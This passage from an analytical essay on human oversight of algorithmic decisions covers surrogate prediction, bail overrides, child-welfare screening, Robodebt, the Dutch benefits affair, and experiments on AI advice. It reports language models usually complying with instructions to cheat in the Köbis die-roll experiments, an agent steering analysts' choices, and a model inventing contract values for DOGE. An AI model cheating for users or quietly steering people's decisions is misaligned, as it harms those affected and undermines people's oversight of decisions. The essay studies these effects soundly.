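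| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all of them | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Picking answers at random would get about 2.9 right. The couples had been together for ten years on average, but those left to choose their own approach got only about two more right than random guessing would. Each group had only about 21 couples, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gain from asking is large on all three of the researchers' measures of accuracy.

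Asking improved predictions only for the statements the couple had discussed. The statements were chosen to be unrelated to each other, so on the others the predictors did no better than people who had not asked. This may explain why earlier conversations helped surrogates so little. A couple who agreed that neither wants to "be a vegetable" have not discussed whether either would want a ventilator for pneumonia. The people who asked were also no more confident in their predictions than those who had not, so they had little reason to ask again.

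Reading a person during a conversation is a different skill, which psychologists call *empathic accuracy*. In the standard method, developed by William Ickes, two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Their partner watches the recording with pauses at the same points and guesses what they wrote. Raters score how closely each guess matches the entry. Strangers typically score about 20% of the possible points, and close friends and spouses about 30 to 35%.

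Thoughts change from minute to minute, so this method comes closer than a questionnaire to testing whether people can follow a change as it happens. The results suggest that friends follow these changes better than strangers do, but that both miss most of them. However, passing thoughts are different from interests, and an officer can see that a carer is worn out without knowing everything she is thinking.

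*Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people infer mental states, concludes that paying more attention to behavioural cues is likely to increase accuracy only in very specific circumstances. It recommends getting the other person's view directly, instead of inferring it, as the most widely effective method. An officer who spends a morning at the door will therefore learn more by talking to the carers than by studying their faces.

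### People and models on the same targets

Several philosophers and doctors have responded to surrogates' inaccuracy by proposing to predict patients' choices statistically. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces this *patient preference predictor* from the poll-based rule of 2007 to a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and about their own age, religion, education, values and experiences. A statistical model could then estimate what an unconscious patient with similar characteristics would choose.

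Critics object that a person's treatment should follow from their own values, not those of other people of the same age or race. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes and criticises one response, a personalised predictor proposed by Earp and colleagues. The predictor would be a language model trained further on data from the patient, such as social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the approach partly on the ground that surrogates are often inaccurate and find the task very stressful. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, which favours such tools, concedes that research has not yet shown how AI compares with surrogates at predicting what patients want.

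*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four language models with simple statistical methods at predicting how individuals answered two large surveys. On the American General Social Survey, guessing the most common answer among people with the same demographic characteristics was right 58.9% of the time, and a standard regression model was right 62.2% of the time. None of the language models beat the demographic guess. On the World Values Survey, they scored 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points below it.

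More detail about the person does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), language models predicted the answers of 1,567 people from descriptions of them. The models' predictions correlated with each person's real answers at 0.350 on average. The average answer of all the other participants, which contains no information about the individual, correlated at 0.415. However, that average drew on other people's answers to the same question, which the models did not have.

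In both cases, the language models had information about a particular person but did no better than a guess based on people in general. The same was true of the relatives in the stroke study. Neither the survey tests nor the stroke study compared people with language models, and the tasks are too different to show which did worse.

A long interview seems to give a model more useful information about a person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and then had a language model answer the General Social Survey as each of them. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when they took the survey again two weeks later. This is a sensible comparison, because nobody can be expected to predict answers that the person would not repeat. Having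 human readers answer the same survey as the interviewees, using the transcripts, would be even more informative.

There is less evidence on changes of opinion. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compares models with people in a social influence experiment, in which participants could revise their answers in light of other people's and choose whose views to attend to. Compared with people, the models tended to choose peers whose beliefs were slightly further from their own. This shows whether a simulated group behaves like a real one, but not whether a model can identify who is about to change their mind. HorizonBench did test people and models on the same changed preferences, but the people saw a short extract and the models a whole history.

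In a fair test, a person and a model would receive the same interview, ask the interviewee the same number of questions six months later, and be scored on the answers that had changed.

### What a continuing relationship adds

In most of these experiments, the surrogate answers once, without consulting anyone, and never finds out whether the answer was right. This rules out what people do best. An officer who has known the carers for years, for example, can phone one of them, hear in confidence something she would never put on a form, and learn the next week that the new arrangement isn't working. Consistent with this, research by Shapiro, which the American Bar Foundation (2019) summarises, found that effective surrogates knew the patient well, had talked with them often in recent years and were good listeners. This finding describes effective surrogates but doesn't measure how often they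 matched the patient's choice.

Someone who heard a patient state their preferences may also know them when the medical record is wrong. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in several hospitals in which care orders in the medical record matched patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. A system relying on the record alone would have been wrong about most of these patients' preferences, even if it read the record perfectly.

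So the reply is good, but it depends on people actually asking each other. The couples in the last experiment by Eyal and colleagues could have asked each other about any of the statements at any time in the previous ten years. Familiarity can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* reports that earlier discussions made surrogates more confident that they were deciding rightly, but cautions that such discussions might not make them more accurate.

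AI systems can also ask people what they want. Claude did so for about five minutes per person in Anthropic's book exchange, and a council could have a system message every carer each month, which no officer has time to do. The daughter who fears losing a day might tell an officer she trusts but not a system that files her reply with the council. Or she might find it easier to tell the system. The council could test this by having the officer telephone a random half of the carers while the system asks the rest the same questions.

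## What records of real decisions show

For years, staff in courts and welfare offices have seen systems' recommendations and sometimes overridden them, leaving records of both the recommendations and the staff's decisions. Researchers have used these records to study whether staff override recommendations because they know something that is missing from the system's data.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist predicting whether a professor will go to the cinema that night. An equation using the professor's age, subject and introversion gives a 90% chance. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible sociologist would then disregard the equation, which doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare.

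Every official who overrides a recommendation is in effect claiming to have found a broken leg, and Meehl thought that real ones were uncommon. A fracture is easy to verify and obviously keeps a man at home, whereas a carer's tone of voice is less certain and harder to interpret. Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons of clinicians with statistical methods, and the statistical methods did at least as well in all but one. In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions.

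Finding too many exceptions can cancel the benefit of finding real ones. Suppose the day centre's system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the officer overrides it in 18. Six overrides correct a mistake, and twelve replace a right answer with a wrong one. The officer has caught most of the system's ten mistakes, but the total has risen from 10 to 16. In a yes-or-no choice where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only if more than half the overrides are right.

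The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport is right that further facts about the young man could change the figure. But an official who lacks those facts, or misjudges their importance, will be wrong more often if they depart from the 80% estimate.

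### Outcomes that nobody observes

Bail decisions are a convenient way to test this because the judge's task is mostly prediction. The judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Later records show whether released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again, but there is no equivalent record for those kept in jail. So if a judge overrides a recommendation to release someone, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court.

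A judge might also override the tool simply because she is more lenient than the people who designed it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) separate leniency from skill by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If she released 83 of 100 defendants, they ask how the 83 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does will match its misconduct rate, however lenient she is, while one who knows more than the algorithm will have a lower rate.

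She will have jailed some of those 83, so part of the comparison is missing. To fill the gap, Angelova and colleagues use the fact that the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, 12% misbehave when judges release 80% of them and 13% do when judges release 90%. Extending the line to 100% gives 14%, the estimated rate if a judge had released everyone below that score. (These figures are invented.)

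The estimate depends heavily on this step. Angelova and colleagues also tried assuming either the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with the missing outcomes differently, using data from New York City. They started with the most lenient judges, who had released most of their defendants, so most outcomes were known. They then used a machine-learning model to choose additional defendants to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

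### What happened when bail judges overrode the score

In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, using a model's predictions to decide which defendants to jail cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates. The judges had not seen the predictions, so the study compares people with a model and provides little evidence about overrides. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained another model to imitate the judges' decisions from the case files, and it did better than the judges. This suggests that the extra information judges had in the courtroom did not improve their decisions, since a model without it should otherwise have done worse.

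Angelova and colleagues studied overrides in a large city on the American east coast, where judges received a risk score and a recommendation. Their sample has 37,855 cases and 62 judges, from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain, and 18% of all recommendations. Their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates.

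About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random when to override it. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, so some people do spot decisive facts that it misses.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They differed in how they handled information that the algorithm didn't use, such as a defendant's homelessness or an officer's note about mental illness. Angelova and colleagues tested this by modelling the judges' own decisions, as the New York study did. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so the extra information helped them. It only added noise to the decisions of the worse judges, who did less well than their model. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example. They also jailed more low-risk defendants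 after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a violent offence while on release, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar years of experience, but fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

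This is strong evidence that discretion does not generally add insight, but it has less to do with reading people than it seems. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes, and typically included no questions to the defendant. An officer who can phone the carers has much better sources than these judges had. A court also could not reserve discretion for the skilled 10% of judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

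Evidence from other occupations is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that hiring managers who more often overrode a test ended up with worse staff, and that most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

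People also follow recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, since a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice can point to that advice if the release goes wrong.

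Public scrutiny seems to strengthen this motive without improving decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the vote. Something similar happened in American immigration detention after June 2017, when officials stopped the risk tool from recommending release. The tool then made many more recommendations to detain, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before.

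### Screening calls in Allegheny County

Human judgement looks better in the case of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The tool uses administrative records to score the risk from 1 to 20. At the highest levels of one of its two underlying scores, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

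After the tool went live in August 2016, a technical fault fed it some wrong inputs, often zeros where there should have been a history, so workers saw wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have produced for 11,802 reports. If workers had followed the tool blindly, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation.

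The workers did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Over half of the investigated families in the underestimated group then received services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers were also less likely to act on scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had marked for investigation by mistake, compared with 66% of all the reports it marked.

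These workers had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the call, and they could see the correct values in the same administrative records. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this access, and the workers' practice in judging such records before the tool existed, explain much of the result. Most of the comparison also uses the corrected score as its benchmark. The study mainly shows that workers could tell when the tool had the wrong inputs, and gives less evidence that they could improve on it when the inputs were right.

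Their skill may not last as staff change. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than did senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool arrived. If newer workers never learn to read the raw records, they may not notice the next fault.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with those the tool's scores alone would have produced. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis. The table gives the corrected shares of children whose cases went to investigation, counting only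 cases where workers had a choice.

| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool's scores alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers avoided most of the disparity that the tool would have produced on its own. This is partly because the tool alone would have selected more children of both groups for investigation, but its relative gap would also have been larger. It would have selected Black children 36% more often than white children, while workers with the tool selected them 16% more often. The table also shows almost the same gap for workers with and without the tool, so workers kept the tool from widening the disparity but scarcely reduced the existing one.

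In a post with the same title as the paper, GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, describes a worker who consulted the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison sentence because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A statistical model can learn that old sentences matter less, but only on average. The worker was judging whether this sentence still mattered for this family, though nobody recorded enough to check whether that judgement was right.

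It is unclear whether such judgements made decisions more accurate. On the original data, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children, and workers using the tool were correct for 46.5%. On the corrected data, the tool alone was correct for 48.4% and workers using it for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think either can be called more accurate. An investigation can also change what happens to a child, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the prediction behind it was right.

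Risk scores can sometimes help correct human judgement. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection risk tool, found that access to the tool reduced unwarranted racial disproportion in investigations among children with low scores. This may be because workers without a score compared a Black child with a stereotype, while those with a score compared the child with other low-risk children.

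### Predictions and interests

All these tools turn a fixed set of records into a score. The bail tool, for example, adds up points for factors such as age and prior convictions. The Allegheny tool dates from 2016, and even the field experiment published in 2025 concerns a risk score. An official can tell a language model about the broken leg and ask for a new recommendation, which was impossible with the bail score. This might reduce the need for overrides, or it might let an official keep arguing until the model recommends every exception he believes in. Field records of officials overriding a language model are still scarce, so most of the evidence on newer systems comes from experiments on deference to AI advice.

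The more serious limit is how the studies measure success. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, which makes a fair test of prediction possible. But a defendant also has an interest in keeping his job and being home with his children, and jailing him can greatly harm both interests even when the decision looks accurate. A child may be safer after an investigation, or may suffer from an intrusive one that finds nothing.

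The workers in Allegheny County did not share the tool's target. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring them on it to judging a player "at a game they are not actually playing". This argument could also excuse bad predictions, so anyone who uses it to defend overriding the tool should say which other interest the override served and how anyone could tell.

None of these studies tested whether an official noticed that somebody's interests had changed. Two well-known failures of automated decisions provide more detail on this, because official inquiries established what information the systems received, what people knew, and when.

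### Robodebt

Australians on certain welfare payments had to report their earnings every fortnight. In 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the welfare agency began comparing these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. Where it lacked details of when someone had earned the money, it spread the year's income evenly across 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the person had reported, the agency asked for an explanation and raised a debt if the person did not provide a satisfactory one.

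For example, a casual worker might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. But her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$500 in each of the thirteen fortnights she claimed for.

The agency's own files showed that her circumstances had changed. Her fortnightly reports recorded no earnings in the second half of the year, but the calculation treated the conflict between the reports and the average as a sign that she had lied. Someone who did not answer a letter might have moved house, fallen ill or thrown away years of payslips, and the agency could also treat each of these as a failure to disprove the debt. The agency could have avoided these mistakes without any advance in machine learning. An officer looking at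 when she had worked could have seen the problem, and a slightly better computer program could have detected it.

Some people did notice the problem. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes internal legal advice from 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to ministers for approval omitted this advice. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts. That year, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it did not apply his reasoning to everyone else either.

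The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, just before it conceded a test case in court. In 2020 it promised to repay about A$720 million. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The error began with the calculation, but officials kept the scheme going for years after others had told them what was wrong.

A system that detected more would have produced fewer false debts, but it would have been less useful against managers who had already been warned. Keeping people involved did not protect the public either, because those who understood the error, such as Taylor, lacked the authority to stop it.

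### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Much of the harm in the Dutch case came after the risk scoring that Frost criticises, when officials decided how much parents had to repay for an irregularity. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax office often reclaimed the whole allowance for the year. A missing signature or a small unpaid sum could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. After a 2013 scandal about organised benefit fraud, politicians had demanded a hard line. The tax office read the law as requiring all-or-nothing repayment, and the highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

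The scoring model could not distinguish a muddled form from a dishonest one. It also used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority judged discriminatory in 2020. These faults affected who came under suspicion. Officials then had the files, and many spoke to the parents by telephone or had their letters of objection. They could have learned that a family had made a small mistake and was losing its home over it.

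In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax office, wrote a memorandum about a group of parents whose benefits the office had stopped because of suspicions about their childminding agency. She concluded that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation for more than 200 families in the same case, but most parents waited years for it.

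In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the government, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The cabinet resigned the following month. The remedies that Bovens and Zouridis proposed for automated offices depend on citizens speaking up. These parents did, but for a long time the officials and judges who heard them applied the rule anyway. The gravest failure was that people knew about the hardship and weighed it badly, and being better at noticing hardship would not have fixed that.

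This counts against a simple version of the case for human judgement, but removing people would not necessarily have helped. An adviser, an ombudsman, lawyers, journalists and a few stubborn members of parliament also brought about the eventual correction. A system that applied the all-or-nothing rule automatically would have produced the same demands, and there might have been no memorandum to find.

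### A language model and veterans' contracts

In early 2025, the United States Department of Veterans Affairs was deciding which of its contracts with private companies to cancel. The law gave officials wide latitude, and their choices affected patients who would never see the contracts. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) describes the program that Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used to help with the decision. Lavingia had no background in health care or government. His program used language models to read each contract and label it "munchable" if the department could do without it.

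The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so a description of who depended on the service could be left out. The model also made things up from the text it did receive. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. More than 2,000 contracts ended up with the label.

ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled. One paid to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another paid for tools to measure and improve nursing care. Those descriptions suggest a loss to patients, but not that the model caused the loss. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, and Lavingia said he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output.

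The record available to outsiders does not show how often staff rejected the label, or why. The department had cancelled nearly 600 contracts by then, far fewer than the model had marked, so officials evidently did not cancel everything on the list. They may have kept contracts for services they knew patients relied on, or they may not have reached the rest of the list yet. Repeating Angelova and colleagues' analysis here would require the model's label for each contract, the official's decision and reason, and a later measure of what happened to the patients. Nobody can observe what would have happened if officials had cancelled the contracts they kept.

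## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

An experiment can show what an official would have decided with different advice, which field records seldom do, because researchers vary the advice at random. Experiments can therefore test a common proposal for sharing the work, in which an AI system analyses the records and recommends an option, and a person adds context and makes the final decision. The proposal makes sense only if the person's decision depends on something besides the recommendation.

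### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) introduces an experiment testing the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who give the full account in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The programme had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4% to be worth expanding, but the analysts' estimate of its effect depended on four choices they had to make first.

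*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for each choice. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the share of analysts who sided with their agent.

| Choice | Options | Sided with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
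| Comparison | Compare farms' yields with statistical adjustment, or compare how yields changed over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent argued honestly for its option, without distorting the data, and had instructions to give way if the evidence went against it.

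On average, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time. Because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, someone who ignored the agent would still agree with it half the time. Analysts chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when it favoured the other. The difference between these rates means that the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices, unless some analysts reacted against the agent.

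Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered four effects to measure before the trial:

| Effect of the agent's lean on | Percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical choices | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a view the analyst had already stated | +53 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that did not fit the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

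The first two effects are far too large to be due to chance. The second comes from analysts who had taken a side before hearing the agent's case. When the agent argued for the other side, 60% switched, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

The evidence of an effect on the final recommendation is much weaker. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. The p-value of 0.069 is one-sided, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, and was 0.037 before adjustment for the analysts' characteristics. A rough calculation from the adjusted figures gives a 95% interval of about −5 to +40 percentage points, so the true effect could be negligible or large.

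The analysts' final recommendations still seem to have depended on the agent's earlier advice. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysts probably compared their estimate with the cooperative's threshold, but the coin flips had already moved that estimate. An officer at the day centre could likewise reject the system's proposed hours after accepting its choice of which carers to count.

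### Whose reasons they were

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. When asked to justify those choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who gave it most of the credit.

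The 15% figure is less damning than it looks, because someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will normally give the reason without saying who suggested it. TecnoAndroid adds that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up intellectual independence. That is fair, but most of the analysts would have made the opposite choice, with equally good reasons, if they had been randomly given the opposite advice. Their reasons show that the choice was defensible but don't explain why they made it. A councillor who asked an officer about the opening hours might get a reasonable answer and never learn that the officer would have defended different hours after advice from a different system.

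Several features of the trial limit what it can show about everyday work. Herdagdelen and colleagues made the leans deliberately strong in order to measure them, and an agent with milder views would probably have less influence. Both options were always defensible, so the trial can't show whether the analysts would have rejected bad advice. It also had no human adviser with randomly assigned views for comparison, and people might defer to a persuasive colleague almost as often.

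Another 11 analysts chose to work without the agent. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used it, and their median time was 90 minutes, against 65 for those with the agent. The agent may well have helped, but the trial cannot show how much, because the analysts who worked without it had less experience on average.

A more important limit for judgement about stakeholders is that the analysts knew nothing about the farms beyond data that the agent also had. They could draw only on their statistical training and their own priorities to challenge the agent's arguments. The proposal, however, gives the person a role because they may know something that the system doesn't, as the call workers in Allegheny County did.

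### How to test the perception of stakeholders

To test whether people still perceive stakeholders' interests when an AI system advises them, the trial would need to give them cues to those interests and have a known answer to check their judgements against. Researchers could interview real carers twice, six months apart, in enough detail to establish what they wanted and how they were coping. Each officer would then receive a carer's file, and half of the officers would also speak to her by phone. The AI system would be randomly assigned to argue either that her needs had changed or that they had not. In half of the cases nothing should have changed, so that officers gain no advantage by seeing exhaustion in every carer.

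The officers would first write down anything that struck them, which measures noticing. They would then estimate the chance that the carer needed different hours, which measures updating, and finally choose the hours, which shows how they weighed everything. Some officers would do this without an agent. If officers who had heard a tired voice on the telephone accepted the agent's claim that "nothing has changed" as readily as those who had only the file, the officer would be adding little. The proposal would gain support if the call made officers resist the agent when it was wrong but not when it was right.

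### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. The second error is more likely at the day centre, where a recommendation of "no change" gives the officer no reason to go and look.

Skill does not reliably protect people from being misled. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six is a small sample, but the result gives reason to doubt that the best staff are the safest to pair with a tool. In another experiment, estate agents and students saw property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as the students, but the students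 admitted it, while the agents mostly credited their professional judgement.

Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi tested how AI hints affect people's willingness to admit ignorance, in five experiments with 3,132 participants, summarised by TecnoAndroid. Participants answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. Far fewer did so when they saw an AI hint. The hints were deliberately wrong, and accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence almost doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. Real advice is often right, so we can't infer much about the overall harm from these results. The drop in "I don't know" still matters, because feeling unsure is what prompts an officer to telephone the carers.

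### Advisors, coaches and delegates

People do not always defer to AI advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for the colours. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The *Advisor* recommended a move the player could edit. The *Coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. The *Delegate* made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Players could move without the help on any turn.

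Zhu and colleagues scored each group by the value it gained from trading, as a share of the most it could have gained. Groups without AI had scored 0.537 in an earlier study.

| Kind of help | Share of offers made with it | Change in group score | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 55% | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | 43% | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | 49% | +0.084 | 19% |

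Players preferred the Advisor, but only the Delegate seemed to raise the score. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a "human filter", in which people who had the chance ignored the model's proposals or edited them towards smaller and more even swaps.

The gain from the Delegate is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.033, but rose to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help. The gain of 0.084 is also suspiciously large, because adding it to the borrowed baseline of 0.537 gives 0.621. The model scored only 0.595 in simulations where it played every seat, whereas the human players delegated only about half of their offers. Chance or the borrowed baseline probably accounts for part of the gain.

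Advisor and Delegate games produced almost the same number of successful AI-assisted trades (158 and 160), and these were worth nearly the same. The games differed mainly in the trades that people proposed by themselves, which were worth more in the Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think that good AI offers raised the standard for everyone, but if so, the Advisor's offers should have raised it too. They concede that skilled bargainers may have chosen to play without AI help when their only alternative was the Delegate.

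For a decision about stakeholders, how the game was scored matters more than the statistics. The game represented each player's interests as numbers that were set in advance and never changed. An even swap that lowered the score counted as a failure, though Zhu and colleagues note that such swaps build trust between people who will deal with each other again. An officer who relaxes a system's efficient timetable may be protecting something similar that the system does not measure.

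Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran a field experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either a manager or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned them. Suggested completion dates, which did not change the managers' role, raised timely completion by about 4 points. The managers were using their discretion to match cases to analysts, and presumably knew things about their staff that the algorithm did not.

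### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating a task may change what a person asks for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes experiments using a game in which people report the result of a die roll and earn more for a higher number. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three-quarters when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. Honesty fell to roughly half when they chose which example data to train the machine on, and to between 12 and 16% when they only set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

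People cheated more when the instruction was vaguer, probably because they didn't have to state the lie. Few managers would write "ignore the carers who look exhausted", but a manager at the day centre could get much the same result by telling a system to keep down the cost per place.

Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to language models and to human agents. Most human agents refused to cheat fully when asked, whereas the models usually complied. The requests themselves were not always more dishonest when a machine would carry them out. Explicit prohibitions that named the particular form of cheating reduced the models' compliance, usually without eliminating it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also small, and nobody visibly suffered from the lie. Still, the experiments show that full delegation can remove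 the protection provided by subordinates who refuse an order.

### Oversight as a source of legitimacy

Many governments require a person to oversee their algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued against relying on them. He claims that people are mostly unable to judge the quality of an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, as the policies require. He concludes that because the policies offer a protection that does not work, they legitimise flawed systems without fixing them. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a bad system onto the frontline worker who failed to catch its errors.

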